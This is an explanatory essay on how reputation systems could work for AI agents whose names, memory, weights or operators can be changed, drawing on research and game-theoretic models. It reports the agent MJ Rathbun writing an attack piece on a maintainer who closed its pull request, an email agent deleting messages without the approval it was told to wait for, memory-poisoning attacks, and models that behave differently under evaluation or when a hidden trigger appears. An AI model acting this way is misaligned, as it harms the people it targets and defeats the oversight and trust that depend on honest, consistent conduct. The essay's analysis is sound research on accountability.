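# Track Records and Reputation for AI Agents Whose Identities Can Be Reset

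## What an AI agent is made of and what a reset changes

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with limited supervision. Agents now deal with people and other agents that have never met them and need some way to decide whether to trust them. Online markets had a similar problem with human sellers and addressed it with reputation systems. eBay, for example, attaches buyers' feedback to the seller's account. The accumulated feedback is a track record, which is evidence of what the seller has done. The seller's reputation is what later buyers conclude from that record and act on. *Synergy* (2026), a design for a general-purpose agent, argues for doing the same with agents because, without a lasting identity, every interaction starts from zero and every counterpart is a stranger.

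A human seller who opens a new account is still the same person, but no part of an AI agent has to stay the same. Whoever runs the agent can rename it, erase its notes, replace its model or start a second copy, often within minutes, while everyone else still judges it by its past. An identity reset is any change that breaks the link between an agent and that past.

A hypothetical freight-booking agent compares quotes from hauliers and books lorries for shippers. It has handled 2,000 jobs, of which 10 failed, for example because the lorry missed the pickup or was too small for the load. Shippers who look the agent up see this record on its public page and hire it. The agent's operator, the company that set it up and runs it, is about to replace the model with a newer one, but nothing on the public page will change.

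### The parts, and who can change them

An AI agent runs on a model, which is made up of weights, the numbers learned in training. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the weights, and the freight operator and many others pay to use them. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2025 index in which most agent products rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Products that share a model differ in the written instructions the model receives, the tools it may use, its stored memory, and the code that ties these together. The weights and these other parts make up the agent's configuration, which determines how it behaves. An instance is one running copy of the agent.

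Each of these parts is important. Hu and colleagues report that just telling a model to adopt a certain persona, without changing its weights, can raise the toxicity of its output up to sixfold.

Outsiders see almost nothing of the agent except its identifier, which is an account name or a cryptographic key (a secret number that lets its holder prove that a message came from them). The operator behind the identifier may be acting for someone else, the principal, who in this case is the shipper who wants the load moved.

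| Part | Who can change it | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by updating or withdrawing a model; the operator, by choosing another | Rarely, unless someone announces it |
| Instructions | The operator, and in some designs the agent itself | Hardly ever, since the text is usually private |
| Tools and connecting code | The operator, or whoever maintains the software | Only when the agent gains or loses an ability |
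| Memory | The operator, the agent, or an attacker who plants false entries | Only on raising something the agent no longer has on file |
| Account or key | The operator, or the platform that issued it | A new name is visible; the old agent behind it is not |
| Operator | The current operator, by selling or handing over the account | Not without a registry, a list linking identifiers to facts such as who runs the agent |
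| Developer | The operator, by moving to another company's model | Rarely |

An episode from February 2026 involved nearly all of these parts. An agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project wants a human behind every contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post attacking his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own machine. Its operator later came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh, described running it on a separate virtual machine, with accounts in its own name and models from several providers in rotation, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The agent's personality was set in a text file, SOUL.md,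 which either the operator or the agent could rewrite, as The Decoder also noted. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines, "Don't stand down" and one about championing free speech, had been added or changed. A stranger reading the agent's GitHub history would have little chance of tracking such changes.

### Four resets

The simplest reset is a new account. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to its own agents, describes starting an agent with a single command. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account at the time of the Rathbun affair, according to Shambaugh. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that Rathbun's operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The GitHub account went quiet. But the soul file is public,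 so anyone, including the operator, could load it into a fresh installation under another name. With the same models and files, the new agent would probably behave much as Rathbun did, but a maintainer who looked it up would find no history under the new name.

An agent keeps its name when its memory is wiped or edited. In OpenClaw, an agent's memory consists of plain text files on the operator's disk, and according to the documentation there is "no hidden state" beyond them. If someone deletes a line, later sessions have no trace of the event it recorded unless another file also mentions it. OpenClaw can also import notes from other agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, so an agent may hold an account of work it never did. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2 per cent success rate, using only ordinary queries.

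An agent can also lose memory by accident. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was far larger, and by her account, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, its size triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long working text to fit what the model can take in. The agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting emails. (Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and thought she might have missed one, so compaction may not be the only cause.) The agent still had the same name and model, but its good record in the test inbox was evidence about how it behaved with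 the instruction to wait.

Replacing the weights can leave both name and memory in place. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had an AI agent, Claudius, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius kept its name while the underlying model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then to 4.5. It lost money early on, but weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase, so a supplier who had judged the shop by its first months would have underestimated its later performance. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new weights, because Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, added tools such as a customer database, and counted a set of compulsory checking procedures among the most effective changes. Throughout, Claudius remained so eager to please that staff could talk it into bad deals. New weights therefore make an agent's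 past conduct a less reliable guide to its future conduct, but some habits may survive the change, and an outsider cannot see which ones.

Copying an agent creates a different problem, because two agents can then share one track record even though nothing has been lost. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe copying an agent's directory to two servers, which leaves both copies with the same identifier. The copies also have the same memories and an equal claim to everything the agent did before it was copied. Each then takes its own jobs, and a failure by one goes on the record that the other also uses to get work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the question of which of two such copies is the original, and nothing in the files can answer it.

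Zhao and Zhao's rules treat a second instance running from the same saved state as a replica with a shared history, and an independently governed copy as a fork, which must take a new identity. Moving an agent to a new server or model is a migration. The old host first stops work and loses its authority to act, then the new host loads and checks the saved state before the agent resumes. This scheme works among copies that follow its rules. It doesn't cover a rogue copy that has its own working passwords, or an imitation that an outsider builds by querying a model many times and training another on the answers, a technique Hu and colleagues discuss.

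How much of an agent any of these changes destroys depends on how the agent is defined. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) considers deleting a stored set of weights. This destroys an agent defined as those weights, but only shrinks one defined as a whole family of models. An agent defined as a set of goals loses nothing as long as the goals persist somewhere. Language models have no natural boundary that would make one of these definitions correct, so whoever keeps a track record has to choose one.

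### Prediction, deterrence and accountability

The choice depends on whether the record is meant to inform people or to punish bad behavior. Hu and colleagues describe reputation as serving both purposes, and they conclude that it cannot govern language-model agents at all.

The informational role of a track record is to help predict future conduct from past conduct. The freight agent has failed in 10 of 2,000 jobs, so a shipper might put the chance of failure on the next job at about 0.5 per cent. A standard 95 per cent interval, which allows for chance variation, puts the underlying rate between roughly 0.24 and 0.92 per cent. But the calculation assumes that job 2,001 will come from the same process as the first 2,000, so it does not account for a change in that process.

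Deterrence works before anything has gone wrong. Uber drivers can lose access to the platform if their rating falls below a set threshold, and those who know this have a reason to behave well. Deterrence requires someone who stands to lose from a bad record and can change their behavior to avoid one. Other people must also be able to see the record. In a model by Nowak and Sigmund that Hu and colleagues cite, people keep helping strangers to protect their own reputation only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up 2 and the recipient gains 10, *q* must exceed one fifth. Resets that hide an agent's past lower *q*.

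A track record can help predict behavior without deterring bad behavior. For example, a buyer can use crash-test results to predict how a car will behave in a collision, though the results have no effect on the car. A record can also deter bad behavior after it has become a poor predictor. A shop that has changed its whole range of goods may still treat customers well to protect its old reviews, though those reviews are now poor evidence about what it sells.

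Accountability means that an injured party can find someone, ask them to explain, and make them pay. An agent's good reputation does not provide this. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, suggests that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent books a trip over the traveller's budget, someone has to work out which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. The software's name is not enough to establish this, because thousands of running instances may share it. Flanagan observes that technical standards have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of a single running instance.

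The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a related distinction in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identification ties each act of an AI to a human principal, while "thick" identification tells the agents themselves apart as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identification serves accountability as defined here. The scholars want thick identification for deterrence, so that penalties can reach the agent that misbehaved, and they think it is much harder to achieve.

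The Rathbun case produced an explanation but no other part of accountability. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. The operator then gave a partial, anonymous explanation that left out why the agent had stayed running for six days after the attack. Nobody had to pay anything, and nobody could check the explanation against full logs. Shambaugh could only estimate what had happened, giving a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without being told to, 20 per cent that the operator had directed it, and 5 per cent that a human had written the post while posing as an AI.

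### Two ways to abuse a changeable identity

Whitewashing is dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. If the freight agent had failed in 400 jobs instead of 10, its operator could close the account, open another and compete the next day as a newcomer with no failures on record. Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite, in which an operator keeps a well-regarded name but quietly changes what runs behind it. Outsiders can't distinguish a dishonest swap from an honest upgrade.

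In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that appear independent. The freight operator might set up fifty fictitious shippers, have each book a trivial job, and collect fifty good reviews. Hu and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Douceur's result that such an attack is always possible when no central authority limits the number of identities.

The freight operator intends neither trick. On Monday it will replace the model and keep the same name, key, memory and company behind them. For prediction, the question is whether a shipper on Tuesday should still expect one failure in 200. For deterrence, it is whether the operator still has as much to lose from a bad job as it had the week before. For accountability, it is whether the shipper can still find someone to pay for a lost load. The answers might differ if the operator instead changed the account, wiped the memory or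 started a second copy.

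## Deciding what the track record should belong to

Anyone who keeps a record for the freight agent has to choose what to file its 2,000 jobs under. The account name is the obvious choice, but the jobs could also go under the running copy that did them, the weights, the full configuration or the company that operates the agent. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that societies should attach obligations wherever doing so is useful, since asking what an AI really is will not settle practical questions of this kind. A track record is useful if it predicts conduct and deters misconduct. It should therefore belong to something that will behave much as it has in the past, that can be penalized, and that nobody can easily replace.

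### Names and running copies

The track record of an account name or key predicts how well future jobs will go only while the same agent is using it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most identities registered under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, are placeholders with no agent behind them. Fabricating a reputation took a single feedback record, which cost $0.0027 on Base, a low-cost network connected to Ethereum.

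Leaving an established name can still be expensive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that depends on the quality of an agent's ratings and the amount of history behind them, both of which bring in work. An agent that starts again under a new name has to rebuild that demand, which may cost far more than registering the name. A penalty on the old name therefore reduces the income of whoever collects the agent's earnings, unless they can rebuild demand quickly.

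Attaching a reputation to an instance works less well, because the instance may exist for only a few seconds. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that launches a swarm of agents to improve the internet connection. Some use a neighbour's network without permission, and when investigators arrive three months later, many of the instances no longer exist. Logs should identify the instance so that someone can reconstruct what happened, but deleting the instance punishes nobody, and an identical one can start at once. A long-running instance does have some history of its own that can affect how it behaves. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that therapy-style and philosophical conversations make a model drift from its trained character about seven times faster.

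### An agent made of files

Zhao and Zhao propose a more durable unit, the persistent agent, which they define as (*I*, *M*, *B*). *I* is the agent's identity file, *M* is its private memory, including unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the software that runs it, the server and the chat account are all replaceable. When an agent only moves to a new model or server, its identity and body keep the same version. Its memory may grow, as long as the memory's history leads back to the earlier state.

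Researchers followed one working agent as it moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then changed from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, code version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks survived. In a separate supervised study, agents began a small calculation under Codex, continued it under a system called Muse and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt. When the researchers killed the process in another run, the task resumed from its saved state, and the software rejected a late reply to the abandoned request.

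Under this definition, copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority to act. Each authorized handover raises a counter, and cooperating software rejects work that carries an older number. If the freight operator copies the agent, only the one authorized copy counts as its continuation and may take job 2,001. A registry can use this rule to decide who may use the old record, but the rule does not help a shipper predict how good the next job will be. Zhao and Zhao say that a different model may change the agent's competence and style, and they do not claim that its behavior stays the same.

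An agent's files can also hold lessons from its past work. In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, Menon (2026) keeps an agent's identity in one text file and its experiences in another, and points out that a new agent started from the same files inherits whatever the old one learned, including mistakes to avoid. *Synergy* describes a related mechanism that scores past episodes of work and retrieves the useful ones for similar tasks. A penalty could therefore change how such an agent behaves later, but only if the operator keeps the lesson on file and the model acts on it.

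Models may not reliably act on what is in their files. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) wrote identity files for 16 invented agents, each with a name, a parent agent, a mission and a set of values. They installed every file on three configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and asked each combination 32 test questions, for a total of 1,536 answers. They asked each question in a new conversation, with the file reloaded at startup.

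The agents gave their parent's name in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but included it in only one of 48 four-sentence descriptions of themselves. In a follow-up with eight of the identities, the researchers reworded the request to list the details they wanted. The number of descriptions containing the agent's name, its parent and its form of address for its collaborator rose from zero to seven. The agents had access to these facts throughout, so a registry that checks identity by interviewing an agent may get a different result if it words the question differently.

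The results on conduct matter more for a track record. Some questions tested whether the agents acted on the values and habits in their files. The three configurations scored 56, 57 and 80 per cent on one set of eight identities, and 66, 56 and 83 per cent on the other set. All three used the same files, so much of the difference probably came from the model. But these scores are rough. Each configuration answered each question once, all three came from one company, and another model graded the answers. When Claude regraded half the answers, it gave exactly the same grade only 48 per cent of the time, and its average was 12.5 points lower. The benchmark also compared separate installations rather than following one agent through a change of model.

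An agent's behavior also depends on what the model identifies as itself, which could be the single running instance, the weights, the persona, or the whole system of model, memory and tools. In experiments by Douglas and co-authors, summarized by Hu and colleagues, changing this identity affected behavior as much as changing the model's goals did. The models' descriptions of themselves also shifted with what the interviewer expected, so asking an agent which unit its record should belong to would not settle the question. The record also needs to include any instruction that tells the model what "you" refers to, because editing it may change the agent as much as giving it a new task.

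The boundary may also affect which penalties work. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless, so both must be punished. Two instances of one model could resemble the twins in either case, and outsiders cannot reliably tell which.

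### Why one copy's failure is evidence about the others

Instances that run on the same weights have the same probability of producing any particular answer when given identical text and settings. If one fails because of something in the weights, the others are likely to fail in the same situation.

Suppose a haulier offers a pickup on "4/3", meaning 4 March, and the freight agent books it for 3 April. Before the mistake, a shipper might have thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had a flaw that made it misread half of all such dates, and that without the flaw it would misread 1 per cent. The chance of an error on any such date was then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. After the mistake, the chance that the model has the flaw rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 85 per cent, and the chance that it misreads the next such date rises to just over 42 per cent. The same 42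 per cent applies to a rival company's agent that runs on the same weights with similar instructions, even if that agent has never made a mistake. If a human clerk had made the error, the shipper would have learned much less about a clerk at another firm.

The inference is weaker when the agents do different jobs. *different senses in which two ais can be the same*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a debate in which one model plays both debaters and the judge. The debaters are in matching positions and may share habits of thought, but the judge's role is easy to distinguish from theirs, and training may have given it quite different incentives. But some faults spread across tasks. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated requests.

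A shipper who divides loads among five agents running on the same weights is less protected than one who uses five agents with different weights. Registries should record which weights each agent used for each job so that they can pool failures across agents that share weights. But a bad record does no harm to the weights themselves. The developer can retrain them, and an operator can switch to different ones by changing a setting.

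### The full configuration

The full configuration predicts conduct best because it includes everything that determines how the agent behaves, but recording it takes a lot of work. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that logs the instructions, the complete text assembled before each call to the model, every tool definition and tool call, each use or change of a memory, and changes to files. The tool also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, because a provider may change the model behind a stable name, though matching names don't prove that the weights stayed the same.

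*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes a fingerprint of the model in an agent's identity. Thousands of agents may share a model and therefore a fingerprint, so the design also includes a record of behavior, a cryptographic key and a link to the human who delegated authority to the agent.

A configuration has no income or assets, so a bad record harms only the people who use the configuration. If a registry treats every change as a new configuration, those people can get rid of the bad record by editing one word of the instructions.

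### Operators and developers

The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides what to check before the agent acts. An operator that checks carefully will probably keep doing so after changing models, so its record has some predictive value even when the software is new. The operator can also lose customers and have to pay damages. Leibo and colleagues say that human accountability relies on "identity friction", meaning that people cannot easily change their bodies or social ties to escape punishment. Companies have less of it, because they can close to avoid their debts and reopen under another name. An operator may also be only an anonymous account, as in the Rathbun case.

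Even a known operator cannot prevent every harm its agent causes. Arbel and colleagues compare such an operator to an employer whose worker commits a murder that no reasonable supervision would have caught. They want penalties to reach AIs directly, through companies that humans own and AIs run. But an operator who cannot foresee each of an agent's decisions can still have an incentive to test more carefully or to stop using an agent that often fails.

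Developers are the hardest to replace. Leibo and colleagues note that the underlying models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies. Those companies have assets and can correct a fault for everyone who uses the model. But a developer's overall record is a poor guide to any one agent, because the same developer supplies both careful and careless operators.

| Unit | Does its past predict its future? | Does a penalty reach it? | How cheaply can someone replace it? |
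|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Only while the same agent stays behind it | Yes, through lost business, unless its holder can rebuild quickly | Nearly free to create, slow to build up again |
| Instance | About as well as its configuration does, apart from drift | No, since identical copies remain | For the cost of computing time |
| Persona with memory | Partly, but the model also matters | Only if the lesson stays on file and the model acts on it | Free to copy, slow to build from nothing |
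| Weights | Well for faults in the model, poorly for faults elsewhere | No | With a changed setting for the operator, at great expense for the developer |
| Full configuration | Best of all, on similar jobs | No | With one small edit |
| Operator | Moderately well, through its habits of checking | Yes, if someone can find it and it has assets | At the cost of a new company, or sometimes just a new account |
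| Developer | Poorly for any one agent | Yes | Hardly at all |

### The argument that agents cannot carry a reputation

In a paper for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, Hu and colleagues argue that reputation mechanisms are unsuited to language-model agents. They describe human reputation as a loop in which a person acts, others reward or punish the act, their judgments add up to a reputation, and the reputation influences who gets the next job. The loop depends on eight preconditions, all of which Hu and colleagues trace to the human body, because a body persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate.

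They then identify four features of agents that break these preconditions:

- **Modular assemblage:** an agent has no fixed boundary, because someone can change its model, instructions, tools or memory separately.
- **Persona fluidity:** its character comes largely from training and written instructions, and can switch or drift.
- **Detachable memory:** its weights do not change during use, so any lessons sit in outside files that someone can erase.
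- **Trivial fungibility:** anyone with the files can copy, delete or replace it at almost no cost.

The table lists the preconditions and the features that Hu and colleagues say break them. The last column adds to their argument by separating what a forecast needs from what a deterrent needs.

| Precondition | Meaning | Features said to break it | Does prediction need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the ratings is the one the next customer meets | Modular assemblage, fungibility | Yes |
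| Behavioral continuity | Past conduct is a guide to future conduct | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | Yes |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly, so each has a future to protect | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | No |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember what happened | Detachable memory, fungibility | Only the community's |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | Yes |
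| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts and changes behavior | Detachable memory, fungibility | No |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Modular assemblage, fungibility | Only for judging newcomers |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and behave better | Detachable memory, fungibility | No |

According to Hu and colleagues, several failures follow. Identifiability fails because ratings attach to a name, and the configuration behind that name can change. Predictability fails because agents drift, providers update models without notice, and some models behave well under evaluation but differently in use. Credibility then fails because customers trust a score that no longer reflects the agent's conduct. As a result, they may give the agent riskier work, and blame may shift from the operator to a score that nobody is responsible for.

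The last failure is a lack of rehabilitability, meaning that punishment cannot reform the agent. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail. It may write something remorseful, but the lesson disappears when its working text resets. Deleting the agent doesn't remove the offender either, because someone can start the same configuration again in seconds.

Dishonest operators can exploit these weaknesses in three ways. In configuration-swap laundering, an operator quietly changes the agent behind a well-rated name. Clean-slate laundering is Hu and colleagues' term for whitewashing. In fork laundering, an operator clones a trusted agent, for example by training a copy on its answers, and then modifies the clone, which gains credibility because it behaves like the original.

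### How well the replies to objections hold up

Companies have reputations even though they have no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that there are people with bodies behind a company, since shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is true, but the same people are behind any agent the company operates. If their losses are enough to make a company's reputation work, they can also give the company a reason to protect its agent's reputation. The reply therefore rules out reputation only for agents with no such people behind them.

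The obvious alternative is to hold the operator accountable. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, where the operator is identifiable. They say it will work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because a human will be blamed for decisions they barely controlled, and that it won't work at all for agents without a principal. Leibo and colleagues share part of this worry, because an owner may die or hide behind shell companies while the agent keeps running. This argument is convincing for agents whose operator nobody can find. It does not show that a market should stop holding identifiable operators accountable, or that it has to admit agents whose operators it can't identify.

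Better training may also make models more stable. Hu and colleagues answer that this would reduce persona fluidity but leave the other three features in place. They add that alignment is a property of a particular configuration, not of the agent as a lasting entity. This is a good reason not to trust an agent's name after its configuration has changed. But it also implies that a configuration can have stable properties, which a track record can measure.

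Hu and colleagues' reply about continual learning has a similar problem. Agents that learn from experience might respond to punishment, but the paper objects that learning would make their behavior less consistent. It also treats frozen weights as a defect, because they prevent an agent from learning from a penalty. Both points are fair, but they concern different functions of reputation, since frozen weights hinder deterrence but help prediction. A human courier may grow careless after years of good reviews, while a frozen configuration given the same kind of job should go on failing at roughly the same rate.

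The argument therefore weakens the case for reputation as a deterrent much more than the case for reputation as a predictor. Deterrence can still partly work, because the operator can respond to a penalty when the agent cannot. Hu and colleagues cite RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of agents, which succeeded with persistent identities, stable configurations and no adversarial manipulation. They take this as confirmation that reputation works when its preconditions hold, and say that the open web does not meet them. A registry or marketplace could try to enforce some of those preconditions.

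A track record is still most informative about ordinary jobs like those the agent has already done. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which models behaved well until a particular trigger appeared, and safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. Thousands of low-value loads delivered on time are therefore weak evidence that an agent will deliver one very valuable load, particularly if someone has a reason to steal it.

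### Using more than one unit

Hu and colleagues propose replacing reputation with constant monitoring and automatic limits on what agents can do. Their proposal includes configuration binding, a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Resetting a reputation after a change makes sense only if it meant something before the change, so they partly concede that reputation is useful.

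Strict binding would not work for the freight agent. Its memory changes with every job, so its record would never cover more than one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge an unsolved "granularity problem", and a registry would have to decide which changes are large enough to matter.

Binding a track record to an agent's configuration also allows whitewashing unless the failures are recorded elsewhere too. An operator with 400 failures could slightly change its agent's instructions and appear to have none. To prevent this, the failures have to stay on the operator's record even when they no longer count as evidence about the new configuration.

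A track record tied to only one thing cannot stop all three kinds of laundering. A record tied to the agent's configuration exposes a swapped model if someone can verify what is running. A record tied to the operator carries over to a new account if the registry knows who the operator is. A clone that behaves like the original cannot claim a record tied to the original's key unless it has also stolen the key.

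The freight agent's page should therefore keep its name and key, identify the operator, and label each job with the configuration and weights used for it. On Tuesday, after the model change, the page would still show 2,000 jobs and 10 failures for the operator, all under the old configuration, and no completed jobs under the new one. A shipper could see that the operator has a good record to protect and that the new model has no freight record yet.

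## Working out whether abandoning an identity would pay

The freight agent's page can deter its operator from cheating only if the operator would rather keep the page than cheat and start a new one. Economists have studied this choice since the early years of eBay. Their models show how free name changes harm a market, and when an agent with an excellent reputation would do better to steal.

### A market where names are free

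In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) imagine a large population of players who are paired at random each period. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a freight deal, cooperating might mean paying on time or sending the lorry as promised.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
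|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 1, they get 1 | You get −1, they get 2 |
| **You cheat** | You get 2, they get −1 | You get 0, they get 0 |

A player always gains exactly 1 by cheating (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1). At the end of each period, a share *α* of the players leave permanently and the same number of new ones arrive. Players don't know when they will leave, but they stay for 1/*α* periods on average. Everyone can see each identifier's past actions, but not who is using it.

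If players cannot change identifiers, a simple rule is enough to keep them honest. They cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and they cheat anyone who broke it last time. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now. If they are still in the market next period, which has probability 1 − *α*, their partner cheats them and they get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore pays only if 1 > 2(1 − *α*), which means more than half the players leave every period. With less turnover, everyone always cooperates and earns 1 per period, the highest average the game allows.

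This rule fails when name changes are free. A player can cheat, drop the name and come back as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. A player who does this every period earns 2 each time instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick cite a 1998 newspaper report of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and she had to leave, she told new stories in other groups, and in the last one she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

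In theory, collective punishment restores cooperation. Everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and from then on everyone cheats everyone. A new name does not protect the cheat, because the punishment falls on the whole market. The cheat gains 1 and then loses 1 in every remaining period. There are (1 − *α*)/*α* remaining periods on average, so cheating brings no net gain if *α* is at most one half.

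But people make mistakes. If one player hits the wrong key or loses their connection, the others see a cheat, and cooperation ends for good. Players could agree to punish for only a few periods, but this works only in small markets. Suppose 10,000 agents each make a mistake once in 1,000 deals. There will be about ten mistakes per period, and only about one period in 22,000 will have none, so players will hardly ever stop punishing.

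### The price of distrusting newcomers

Treating newcomers badly does discourage people from abandoning an identity. In Friedman and Resnick's "paying your dues" strategy, veterans in good standing sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. After one period of this, a newcomer becomes a veteran. A veteran who cheats when the rules don't allow it can escape punishment by changing names, but must then go through the newcomer period again.

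Veterans don't have to collect dues every time. A returning cheat who meets a veteran collecting dues gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. One who meets another newcomer loses 1, because as a veteran it would have collected dues from that newcomer and earned 2. In a large market where mistakes are rare, the expected loss is (1 − *α*)(2 − *α*) multiplied by the probability that veterans are collecting dues. To cancel the gain of 1 from cheating, that probability has to be 1/[(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)].

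Each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, for a net loss of 1. The average loss is *α*/(2 − *α*) per player per period. The table lists this loss for several rates of turnover.

| Players leaving each period | How often veterans must cheat newcomers | Loss, as a share of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |
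| 25% | 76% | 14.3% |

Over a lifetime, each player loses about half a unit, or half the value of one honest deal. This loss is modest in a stable market, but honest newcomers bear it too.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large market with occasional mistakes. Unless veterans are sufficiently better off than newcomers, they will cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Many markets instead start newcomers on small jobs and let them work up, which wastes more in this model because the newcomer loses business and no veteran gains from it. Waiving the dues after a period with no cheating doesn't help much, because a large market has almost no such periods.

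Real markets impose dues on newcomers in various ways. On eBay, some sellers shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send one back. A new freight agent might have to quote below its rivals for a while, or wait for its fee until the load arrives.

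This discipline works only if identities last. According to the formula above, once more than about 38 per cent of players leave each period, veterans could cheat every newcomer every time and still not deter anyone. An agent created for a single job and then deleted never becomes a veteran, so customers have little reason to trust it unless something longer-lived, such as its operator's record, backs it.

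### How people behave when they can erase their ratings

In the dues equilibrium nobody cheats and changes names, because it doesn't pay. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested whether real people reach that outcome, using a laboratory market with 288 participants. A buyer with 10 units of money could send any amount to a seller, the experimenter tripled it, and the seller decided how much to send back. In one version the sellers' ratings were permanent, in another the sellers could erase them for free, and a third had no ratings. New participants joined during the sessions, so a buyer who met an unrated seller could not tell a newcomer from a cheat who had erased their ratings.

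| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average profit on what they sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Erasable ratings did worse than permanent ones on both the amount sent and the profit, though the differences were only borderline significant when Wibral compared session averages (*p* = 0.09 and 0.06, respectively). It is less certain whether erasable ratings were better than none. Sellers seem to have been somewhat more honest, but buyers did not send significantly more.

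Sellers erased their ratings in 28 per cent of the rounds in which they could. In 63 per cent of these resets, the seller had exactly one more bad rating than good. Buyers sent such a seller 3.29 on average but sent a new one 4.88, so it made sense to start again. Buyers distrusted newcomers, but too little to stop sellers who cheated and reset from earning more than those who shared fairly. Dues that would work in theory may therefore fail in practice because nobody makes sure customers charge them.

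*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and colleagues, 2006) estimates the newcomer's discount from real sales. An established dealer sold matching lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price. This discount may be too small to stop a determined thief. A seller who took payment for one lot and sent nothing would have to sell about twelve similar lots under a new name before the discount cancelled out the gain from the theft. However, one or two bad ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay a new seller, so a seller who had only just started had little to gain from starting again.

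### Charging for a name

A market could replace dues with an entry fee. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee itself wastes nothing, because it only transfers money. If the market shares the fees among everyone who took part in the previous period, a player who uses an average number of names gets back about what they paid, while one who keeps changing names subsidizes the rest. But some players would stay just to collect the payments, and those who expect to leave soon would not earn back their fee.

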